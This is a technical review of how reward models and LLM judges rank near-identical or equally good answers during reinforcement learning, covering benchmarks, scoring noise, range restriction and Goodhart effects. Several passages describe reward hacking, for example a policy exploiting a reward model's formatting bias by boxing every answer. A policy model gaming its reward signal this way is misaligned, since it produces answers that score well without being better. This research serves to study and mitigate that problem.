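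Coarse scales also make similar answers harder to rank. Suppose a judge's only error is rounding each score to a whole number. About 27% of pairs get the same score if the quality spread is 1 point, and about 72% do if it falls to 0.25 points. These figures average over where the group's mean lies between two whole numbers. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for scoring research ideas, judges restricted to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same score in more than 40% to 60% of pairs, while reward models with continuous scores tied far less often.

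A judge may not use all the values it is allowed. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. It tied 66.5% of the pairs, while the reference scores tied 16.1%.

A reward model with continuous scores and no scoring noise can still respond erratically to small edits. *reWordBench* (2025) found that all the leading reward models it tested were brittle under minor changes that should not have affected the ranking. Two near-duplicates can then have quite different errors, which do not cancel as described above.

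Even a small error will eventually dominate if it stays the same size while the quality spread shrinks. Suppose the error spread of 0.5 in the first table combines two independent parts, one of 0.48 that shrinks in proportion to the quality spread and one of 0.14 that stays fixed. Accuracy starts at 85% and is still 80% when the quality spread has fallen to a quarter of its original size, but it is only 63% when the spread has fallen to a sixteenth. Accuracy could therefore stay fairly high for much of a training run and then fall, without any change in the reward model.

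### Selecting on the score

Training makes low-scoring answers rare, so the differences that affect the score most tend to disappear first. For example, if the reward model penalises plans that exceed the budget but not plans that include a closed museum, the over-budget plans disappear and the plans with the closed museum remain. The remaining plans still differ in quality, but increasingly in ways that the score doesn't reflect.

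Statisticians call this restriction of range, and they know it best from admissions tests. A university can compare test scores with later grades only for the applicants it admitted, and among those applicants the correlation is weaker than it would have been among everyone who applied. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula for recovering the original correlation. Rearranged to predict the weaker one, it is

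$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality before selection, $r$ is the correlation afterwards, and $u$ is the score spread afterwards as a fraction of the original spread.

If the correlation between score and quality starts at 0.8 and the score spread falls to 30% of its original size, the correlation falls to about 0.37. The share of the variance in quality that the score accounts for falls from 64% to 14%. For normally distributed scores and quality, ranking accuracy falls from about 80% to 62%. The quality spread falls much less than the score spread, to 65% of its original size.

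Selection also makes the errors depend on quality. Among answers with the same score, the better ones are those the reward model underrates. If the errors had stayed independent of quality as the quality spread fell to 65% of its original value, accuracy would have been about 73% instead of 62%. Resolution also gets worse, although the reward model hasn't changed. The smallest quality gap it orders correctly nine times in ten rises from about 1.4 to 2.9 times the original quality spread.

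These figures hold only if selection changes how often each score occurs but not the quality of the answers that get that score. The formula also requires quality to vary linearly with score, with equal scatter at every score. The idealised update in the previous section satisfies the first condition because it preserves the relative frequencies of answers with the same score. A real policy might find new answers that exploit a fixed error, which would lower the quality of the answers that get a given score. Training also does not always narrow the spread of scores. If the scores were exactly normally distributed, the idealised update would shift the distribution upwards without narrowing it.

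A low correlation in a narrow group is poor evidence that the instrument has become worse. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* reports a test of a blood oxygen monitor on healthy young adults, whose true readings after exercise were all between 96% and 99%. The monitor's correlation with a reference instrument was low, but with so little variation between people, it would have been low even if the two devices agreed closely. In admissions research, *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it orders the people who passed.

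Selection can still be very successful as the ranking gets worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) assume that quality and error are both normally distributed. As the score cutoff rises, the correlation between score and quality above it tends to zero, but average quality there keeps rising if quality varies more than error. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

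If the correlation between score and quality starts at 0.8, keeping only the top 1% of answers by score would narrow the score spread to about 31% of its original value and lower the correlation to 0.38. Those answers would still average about 2.1 standard deviations above the original mean quality. The correlation falls slowly as selection gets stricter, and keeping only the top 0.01% would lower it to 0.29.

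How well a reward model ranks answers depends heavily on the shape of its error distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring answers can become negative if very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, and more common than equally large differences in quality. The reward model would then tend to give the higher score to the worse of two high-scoring answers.

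### Near-ties in the reward model's training data

Small differences also make the right order harder to learn. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time when the true reward gap is 1, but only 52.5% of the time when it is 0.1. For a majority vote to identify the better answer with 95% probability, it takes about 11 independent labels at a gap of 1 and about 1,100 at a gap of 0.1. These figures assume that annotators follow the model exactly, and real annotators may find close pairs harder still.

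A reward model learns from all its pairs together, so it doesn't need 1,100 labels for every close pair. If many pairs differ in budget fit, they all help determine its weight, which also applies to pairs where the difference is tiny. Close pairs are also useful for learning how large a gap is. When one answer is far better, almost every annotator chooses it, so the labels barely distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 8. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing answers that are relatively close in reward, for the related reason that the estimated gap can grow without limit as the preference probability approaches 100%.

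Information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another can reduce the data needed to train a reward model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on synthetic choices and simulated response times, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

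Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of the true gap, which they call the margin, in a simulation with 16 items. Each item was both a context and a possible response, and a small neural network defined the true score of every response in every context. They then made a second version of the scores that kept each ranking but spaced neighbouring responses 0.125 apart. For each version they generated preference labels, trained a network of the same design on them, and measured how many pairs it ordered correctly.

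The networks trained on the evenly spaced scores were substantially more accurate, though their advantage narrowed as the amount of data grew. The advantage was largest among the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest original margins. This is good evidence that small margins make learning harder, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit of wider margins comes from more consistent labels and how much comes from the order being more tolerant of errors in the learned scores. The responses also didn't change during training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an existing reward model as a policy converges.

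Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity, which is roughly how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions that matter in the test. In another simulation, choosing training comparisons to improve connectivity raised accuracy when the margins were large enough, but not when they were very small.

On real preference data, margins alone did not predict accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which has many comparisons about safety, had an average margin of 10.8 and an accuracy of 74%. The model trained on SHP had a smaller average margin, 8.8, but an accuracy of 78%, and its training data was better connected to the test pairs. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself had the largest margin, 11.3, and the highest accuracy,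 82%. These margins are in the learned scores, while the simulation varied margins in the true scores, so the two results are not directly comparable. They still suggest that a reward model's accuracy on a policy's late answers will depend both on how small the remaining differences are and on whether the model's training pairs differed in the same ways as those answers.

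## How reward models score nearly identical and equally good answers

A reward model can make two opposite errors when scoring close answers. It can miss a real difference, for example by scoring a Kyoto travel plan that includes a closed museum as high as the same plan without it. It can also score one of two equally good plans clearly higher than the other. Researchers have tested for both errors on fixed sets of answers, which let them control how the answers differ. None of these answers came from a policy partway through reinforcement learning, so the tests show how reward models handle close answers in general.

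### Subtle errors in good answers

Many early benchmarks paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, so a reward model could pick the better answer by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this by having GPT-4o write both answers for most prompts. For chat prompts, they induced it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

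In one example, two explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ by a single word. The correct one describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one has "entanglement" instead. A reward model with 8 billion parameters gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. If the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these scores, the correct answer has barely more than a 50% chance of being preferred. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than both.

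Liu and colleagues also produced every answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. They compared each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one, making nine comparisons per prompt. The reward model with the best overall result was right 89.0% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

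The matched-style accuracy is the most relevant to a converged group, whose answers tend to have similar lengths and formats. It ranged from 65% to 75% among the 20 best reward models. These averages include safety prompts, where the two answers are easy to tell apart because one refuses the request and the other complies. Across all style combinations, the best model averaged 95.7% on safety but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. The mathematics and code pairs are also the most similar to a reinforcement learning group, because one model generated both answers to the same problem.

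Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger model, scores correctness separately from verbosity, but its correctness scores for right and wrong answers in mathematics and code still overlapped heavily.

These scores date from October 2024. *AdaJudge* (2026) still used the benchmark, but newer reward models have also been tested in a harder format. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), reward models pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Some of the wrong answers in its factuality section came from language models instructed to make subtle mistakes. The reward model with the highest overall score, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.6% on factuality, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on prompts with precise constraints, such as answering without the letter "u". Newer reward models can therefore find many subtle errors. However, the answers came from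 20 different language models, so a right and a wrong answer may differ in much more than the error.

A good benchmark score also may not carry over to other answers. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer pairs on which any two of ten reward models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer was better. The same Skywork model came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs, while an older Skywork model came first with 91.6%. These percentages measure how often the judge agreed with a reward model when it disagreed strongly with another, not its ordinary accuracy. They average 50% across the ten models, as expected if one of the two competing models is right and the other wrong on almost every pair. The answers in these pairs are not near-duplicates.

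### Discriminative ability and specificity

Benchmarks of this kind contain a better answer in every pair, so they cannot detect invented differences. Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two failures separately. They assume that the quality $u$ of an answer comes in whole-number levels, on the grounds that there is a limit to the differences people can perceive. Two answers at the same level are equally good. For a pair of answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ below which a score gap counts as a tie, they define

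$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \,\big|\, u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \,\big|\, u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

With a tolerance of zero, accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs. If a benchmark has no equal pairs, its accuracy equals discriminative ability.

Two continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so with a tolerance of zero, specificity would be close to zero for nearly any trained reward model. A larger tolerance raises specificity but also treats some real differences as ties.

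Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a reward model can order every unequal pair correctly and still separate equal ones. Suppose that each score is

$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + \eta(y)$$

where $s$ is the score difference between neighbouring levels, $d$ is a constant and $\eta(y)$ is the error, always smaller than $s/2$ in size. As the previous section noted, errors this small never reverse two answers at different levels, because together they close less than $s$ of the gap. Between two answers at the same level, the errors alone determine which scores higher.

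If the errors are uniformly distributed between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, and $\varepsilon$ is measured in units of $s$, then discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is $1 - \varepsilon^2/2$ and specificity is $\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$.

| Tolerance, as a share of the gap between levels | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 36% |
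| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% |

The average of the two is highest in the last row, at 83%, so no tolerance makes both perfect. When there are only two levels, good and bad, a cut-off halfway between their average scores makes both perfect, because every good answer falls above it and every bad one below. This motivates reward clustering, Viswanathan and colleagues' method of merging close scores. But a real reward model doesn't come with labels for its levels, so any such method has to estimate where they are.

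The argument depends on quality having discrete levels. If quality varied continuously, two answers would almost never be equal, and there would be almost no pairs on which to measure specificity. In practice, it may be enough to treat two answers as equal when careful raters can't agree on which is better.

### Equally correct answers

Viswanathan and colleagues list eight candidate answers to the example prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", six of them correct. Skywork V1, a popular trained reward model, gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly less than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win anything that year. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, but Hsieh scored −8.2 and Strýcová −1.7.

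With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 scored the correct answer clearly higher in 10 of this prompt's 12 pairs with one right and one wrong name, a discriminative ability of 83%. It scored only 4 of the 16 equal pairs as ties, a specificity of 25%.

For a larger test, Viswanathan and colleagues used the "Ties" section of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues wrote the section's 102 prompts by hand with some help from AI models. Each prompt has wrong answers and usually several correct ones, as with "Name a color of the rainbow". Viswanathan and colleagues treated a prompt's correct answers as equally good and its wrong ones as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of their spread.

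| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct answers above all wrong ones | Right-wrong gap larger than the gap among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

All four models were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones than at recognising ties. The last two columns show measures that Malik and colleagues designed for this section, which count prompts instead of pairs. A prompt passes the test in the last column if the lowest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one by more than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Skywork V1 almost always scored every correct answer above every wrong one, yet failed this test on 48% of prompts.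 On those prompts, a policy could gain at least as much score by switching between correct answers as by replacing the highest-scoring wrong answer with the lowest-scoring correct one. Malik and colleagues included the measure because such a reward can push a policy towards less variety among correct answers.

The theoretical model helps estimate the size of these errors. If there are two quality levels and the errors are as large as they can be without ranking a worse answer above a better one, the scores span about twice the gap between levels. A tolerance of 10% of that range is then about 0.2 times the gap. The formulas give a discriminative ability of 98% and a specificity of 36%, close to what the four models achieved. These models' scores for equally good answers therefore seem to differ by nearly as much as their scores for right and wrong answers. This comparison assumes that "spread"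 means the full range of scores.

Assuming that all wrong answers are equally bad may make specificity look too low. "Pink" is arguably a smaller mistake than "Tuesday" as an answer to the rainbow question, so a reward model that scores "pink" higher may be right. This objection is weaker for the correct answers, and only those affect the spread in the last column. The sample of a hundred prompts is also small, and most of the figures in that column have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

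Most importantly for a converged policy, these answers are equally good but not near-duplicates. "Red" and "green", or "Djokovic" and "Halep", have no words in common. Spurious score differences might be smaller between two answers that share most of their text, because more of the reward model's errors could cancel. Testing this requires answers that differ only in wording.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

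*reWordBench* took prompts and answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and altered them in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The alterations included paraphrases, typos, spaces around punctuation and new variable names in code. The study tested seven trained reward models that ranked near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, and three language models that compare two answers directly. Both kinds were substantially less accurate on the altered pairs. The trained reward model that did best on the original pairs was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 alterations.

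Some of the largest failures came from formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer always has its result in a box, and the wrong answer always has its result under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A policy could exploit this systematic error by putting every result in a box.

Ordinary paraphrasing reduced accuracy less. A reward model trained for the study lost 5.0 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary chat prompts, 6.6 on harder ones and 11.8 on safety prompts. A language model wrote the paraphrases, with only small manual checks, so some of the loss could come from real changes in meaning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reran the benchmark on other reward models, also cautions that the benchmark's more natural alterations may not preserve meaning perfectly.

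These accuracy figures compare a rewritten good answer with a rewritten bad one, so the difference in quality can outweigh a change in score caused by wording. A converged group might instead contain eight paraphrases of one plan, and score changes caused by wording would then make up the whole spread. For such a group, the change in an answer's own score after a rewrite is more relevant than accuracy. *reWordBench* found that this change was often large, even for some alterations that barely affected accuracy.

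The study also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores by adding the squared difference between the two scores to the training loss. This reduced the accuracy lost to paraphrasing from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on the harder prompts. Accuracy on the original chat pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, so making a reward model less sensitive to wording can reduce its ability to detect real differences.

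### Agreement with people on answers of similar quality

In all these tests, the researchers decided in advance which answers were better or equal, but open-ended prompts require human judgements. Jiang and colleagues, whose measurements of answer diversity appeared earlier, also collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to 50 open-ended prompts. They correlated these preferences with the differences between the scores that reward models and prompted judges gave the two answers, first on all the pairs and then on the 300 that people most often rated as similar in quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked the pairs in the same order as people did, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

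| Scorer | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B reward model | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| QRM Gemma 27B reward model | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models match people less well on answers of similar quality, and suggest that training on clearly different answers is the cause. The correlations do fall, but restriction of range would lower them too. If human preferences varied 60% as much among the 300 similar pairs as among all 500, the formula in the previous section would lower 0.40 to 0.26, 0.25 to 0.15 and 0.17 to 0.10. With only 300 pairs, chance could explain the remaining differences from the table. The 60% is an assumption, but the calculation shows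 that the correlations could fall this much even if the reward models were no worse at judging close pairs.

The low correlations on the full set are harder to dismiss. Skywork Gemma and QRM Gemma both scored above 75% on RewardBench 2, yet their scores correlated little with people's preferences on these prompts. Jiang and colleagues also tried a much simpler measure, how predictable each answer was to an ordinary language model. Across the dozens of language models they tested, this measure had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with human preferences, higher than every scorer in the table except the Tulu reward model.

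A low correlation doesn't show whether the reward model missed differences that people noticed, gave different scores to answers that people considered equal, or did both. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the study's claims about diversity but do not challenge this part of it.

### Trained reward models and prompted judges

A prompted judge can rate one of two identical answers above the other, whereas a trained reward model with no scoring noise always gives them the same score. Identical answers are the extreme case of near-duplicates, and any difference in their ratings is an error because they are certainly equally good. The table-recognition study and *The Coin Flip Judge?*, both described earlier, found substantial noise of this kind. A judge with this much noise will often rate equally good answers differently within a converged group.

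Inconsistent comparisons are another sign of noise. If the answers have a single correct order, a judge that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A must be wrong at least once. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had judges compare every pair among four answers to each RewardBench 2 prompt. They found such cycles in 5% to 9% of cases, with GPT-5.2 at 5.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 8.2%. A judge that flipped a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time.

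Low cycle rates are weak evidence that a judge can rank near-ties reliably. Rates of 5% to 9% would mean that random errors reversed only about 2% to 3% of comparisons if errors were equally likely in every comparison, but errors are probably most common between answers close in quality. These answers usually sit next to each other in the ranking, and reversing two neighbours creates no cycle because the resulting order is still consistent.

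Judges can also miss differences by giving both answers the same score, which Landesberg's judge did far more often than the reference scores did. Coarse scores may help a judge recognise equal answers, but frequent ties don't guarantee high specificity, because they may fall on the wrong pairs. In Malik and colleagues' results on the Ties section, among the models with the highest overall scores, judges scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 and trained reward models between 67 and 89. These results don't show which kind of model recognises equal answers better, because 60% of the score depends on placing every correct answer above every wrong one and 40% on the size of the gaps, so judges and reward models could reach the same total in different ways.

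Every benchmark that measures accuracy on unequal pairs tests for missed differences in quality. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in *RM-Bench*, and Malik and colleagues tested over 100. Fewer tests cover invented differences between equally good answers, and some studies drop Ties, the only section of RewardBench 2 that includes them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded the Ties prompts because they did not fit its evaluation, and Thies and colleagues also excluded them from their study of calibration.

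For trained reward models with continuous scores, there is more direct evidence that they score equally good answers differently than that they miss subtle errors. The four models in Viswanathan and colleagues' test nearly always separated right from wrong answers, but treated fewer than half of the equal pairs as ties. The evidence for missed errors covers more models, but most of them are older, and their mistakes depended heavily on style. For prompted judges, ties and scoring noise are well documented, but how often they correctly treat equally good answers with different wording as equal is not. None of these tests varies the size of a known quality difference between near-duplicates, which would be needed to measure resolution directly.

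## How a reward model's discrimination changes during training

To tell whether a reward model ranks a policy's late answers less accurately than its early ones, researchers need answers from successive versions of that policy and independent evidence of which answers are better. Tests on fixed sets of answers cannot show this. Several studies have answers from successive versions but no independent evidence of their quality, so they show that the scores changed but not that the ranking got worse.

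### Score gaps before and after PPO

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of reward scores before and after training. The researchers trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on dialogue and summarisation. They sampled two answers from the policy for each of 1,000 randomly chosen training prompts and subtracted one answer's score from the other's. The differences clustered more tightly around zero after PPO than before it.

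Dou and colleagues also plotted the variance of these differences, which declined during training. The plot's axis has marks from 0.2 to 0.6. If the variance fell across that whole range, the standard deviation would have dropped from about 0.77 to 0.45, or by 42%. The typical gap would then have shrunk by less than half, a milder change than they suggest when they write that the reward model "fails" to capture subtle differences.

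The policy's answers became more alike over the same period. Dou and colleagues' similarity measure adds a score for shared wording to a score for shared meaning. It rose from between 0.04 and 0.07 before PPO to between 0.29 and 0.47 afterwards, depending on the dataset. They computed it over the whole test set, so part of the rise may come from answers to different prompts becoming more alike.

Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model gradually loses its ability to distinguish between answers, and they blame the policy's shift away from the reward model's training data. But they measure that ability by the size of the gaps alone. For answers $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to one prompt, their measure is

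$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r(x,s_i) - r(x,s_j)|\big)$$

The absolute value discards the direction of each gap, so a reward model that ranked every pair backwards would get the same result as one that ranked every pair correctly. Dou and colleagues report ranking accuracy only on a fixed validation set of preference pairs, not on the policy's new answers.

### When smaller gaps are correct

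A perfect reward model would also produce smaller gaps between scores as a policy improved. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the scores were the true rewards, and the spread still shrank as the bad answer disappeared. A plot of only the score differences would show the same pattern that Dou and colleagues saw.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 between two answers predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 0.5 predicts 62%. If agreement among careful raters falls from 73% to 62% as the policy's answers converge, the gap should shrink from 1 to 0.5.

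In one kind of training, the gaps ought to vanish altogether. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained small student models to imitate GPT-5 Chat using only its text. Their reward model is a discriminator, which learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's. They prove that the ideal discriminator's score for an answer is

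$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution, $\pi$ is the student's and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. The ideal gap between A and B is then 2.77. If the student improves until it gives A 70% of the time, the ideal gap falls to 0.54, and if it matches the teacher exactly, the gap is zero. A discriminator that still found large differences at that point would be wrong.

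A reward model can give answers widely spaced scores and still rank them poorly. Razin and colleagues trained several initial policies with several reward models. RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest reward variance for every initial policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

Distribution shift can also shrink the gaps, even when the answers haven't converged. Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, damaged pairs of summaries by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. Light damage lowered the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence. Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability for the higher-scoring summary, so it depends only on the gap. With heavier damage, confidence dropped too. A reward model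 can therefore rank badly while its gaps are still wide, and the gaps may narrow only later. Some of that later narrowing may be correct, because heavy damage makes both summaries useless.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, come closest to linking small score gaps to similarity between answers. They report that reward models often give nearly identical scores within a group late in training, when the answers have become more alike. They also found that answers with more similar hidden states, the policy's internal representations of them, had smaller gaps between their scores.

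But their data also give reason to think that many of these small gaps are correct. Answers with the same human label (both preferred or both rejected) had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels, which means that answers with similar hidden states were more likely to be of similar quality. Huang and colleagues measured ranking accuracy only on a fixed test set, so they don't know how many of the late near-ties were mistakes.

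### Scoring noise within a converged group

Even if gaps shrink for a good reason, a prompted judge's noise may hide the differences that remain. Zhang and colleagues call this "discriminative collapse". Their evidence is the earlier example query, where the judge's noise was about as large as the spread of scores within the group.

Noise of comparable size is a more serious problem than it may seem, because the spread in a single round of scoring already includes it. On average,

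$$\sigma_{\text{stable}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{group}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$$

where $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ is the spread in one round, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the variation when the judge scores the same answer again, and $\sigma_{\text{stable}}$ is the spread that would remain after averaging over many rounds. For normally distributed scores, this gives:

| Noise as a share of the group's spread | Share of the variance that is stable | Chance that one round orders two answers as their long-run averages would |
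|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 80% | 36% | 70% |
| 95% | 10% | 60% |

The exact ratio matters a lot here, but a single group of answers gives only a rough estimate of it. Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 answers in their travel-planning runs. A standard deviation estimated from 16 scores has a standard error of about 18%, so a measured ratio of 95% could easily come from a true ratio of 80%.

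Their measurement also has no earlier group for comparison, so it doesn't show that the ratio worsened during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO on such scores, and its average win rate on travel planning was 16.4% both before and after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with a noisy reward, but the reward may have been too noisy from the start.

The judge may also be responsible for the narrow band of scores that Zhang and colleagues describe. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several language models scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 judges gave scores close to 10, the larger one especially often. Convergence could not explain this difference because the solutions were the same. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max, a model from the same family, as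 their judge. It is unknown whether Qwen3-Max also tends to give travel plans high scores, but without a comparison between judges, scores between 0.8 and 0.9 are weak evidence of convergence.

Measurements over more prompts give mixed results on the noise. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on continual training of language models, pools Zhang and colleagues' test over a fixed sample of prompts. The test compares how much a judge's scores vary between answers to the same prompt with how much they vary when the judge re-scores the same answer. The report uses it to screen out unreliable judges, not to follow one judge through training, and treats agreement with human experts as a separate requirement.

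The amount of noise varies between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, noise made up about 42% of the total variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores across questions and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rescoring an answer under identical conditions can miss some of the inconsistency, because a judge's score may also change when the same response is presented differently. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) counts those changes as random error.

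Some judges are much more consistent. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a judge check ten solutions against lists of criteria, ten times each. The judge's verdicts on individual criteria agreed 98.3% of the time. This is good evidence that heavy noise can be avoided, although yes-or-no criteria for reasoning problems are easier to apply consistently than an overall score for a travel plan.

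Even this judge would sometimes give equally good answers different scores. Solutions in the study had between six and seven criteria on average. If the disagreements were independent and equally likely for every criterion, more than a third of groups of eight equally good solutions would contain at least one false difference in score.

### Agreement with people on a policy's own answers

Repeated scoring measures a reward model's consistency, but checking whether its ranking is right requires an outside standard, such as human judgement. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two policies of different quality, neither yet trained with reinforcement learning, answer the same 1,000 instructions. Annotators chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy wrote it. Lu and colleagues then compared these choices with the scores from the best of their ten reward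 models.

The reward model disagreed with the annotators on 35% of pairs according to the paper's abstract, and on about 40% according to its main text. Yet it was good at distinguishing better answers from worse ones when both were already in the dataset. When Lu and colleagues removed the instructions that produced mismatches and retrained, the new policy was significantly better, which suggests the mismatches had been harmful.

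The policies had not been through reinforcement learning, so convergence from it cannot explain the mismatch. Pairs of equally good answers could explain part of it, because the reward model would disagree with annotators on half of these pairs if the annotators had to choose one answer. But for such pairs alone to produce a 35% mismatch, they would have to make up 70% of all pairs, which is hard to believe given that the two policies were chosen for their different quality.

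Distribution shift is a plausible cause of the rest, since the policies' answers may have differed from those the reward model was trained on. But the dataset's pairs may also have been easier. The study is therefore a reason for caution about accuracy at the start of training, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes during training.

### Accuracy on successive policies

Ackermann and colleagues measured how often the reward model and the true reward agree on the order of two answers from the current policy, which is the most relevant quantity here. However, they used a toy task, where an "answer" is a point on a plane and a formula gives its true reward. The reward model, a very small neural network trained on points from the initial policy, ranked those points accurately. Its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first, then began to fall.

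This experiment separates the three explanations better than most. The formula gives a correct order for the points, so the ranking errors are not just disagreements over equally good answers. Retraining the same small network on the same labels, with more weight on points that the current policy was likely to produce, made it more accurate near that policy. Such a network could therefore rank those points better despite their closeness, which leaves distribution shift as the main cause in this task. Ackermann and colleagues also trained language models, but they report gold scores and win rates for those rather than reward model accuracy, so the evidence that accuracy falls comes only from the toy task.

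Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) applied this measurement to language models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Every 50 training steps, they sampled new pairs of answers from the policy and checked whether the reward model ordered them as a gold reward model did. Their training method gives less weight to answers whose advantage would change sign if the reward model's last layer changed slightly. They report that this method improved accuracy during training.

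The method leaves the reward model unchanged. Its accuracy must therefore have improved because the policy produced answers that the reward model ranked more reliably. A reward model's accuracy doesn't decline at a single rate during training, because it depends on which answers the policy produces. But agreement with the gold model doesn't show why some answers were easier to rank. They may have been closer to the training data, less alike or further apart in quality.

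Ma and colleagues tracked their discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above a new answer from the student. Accuracy of 50% would be ambiguous, because either a perfect student or a useless discriminator would produce it. In ordinary training, however, accuracy dipped below 50% six times. When half of each batch of training comparisons came from earlier versions of the student, it did so only once.

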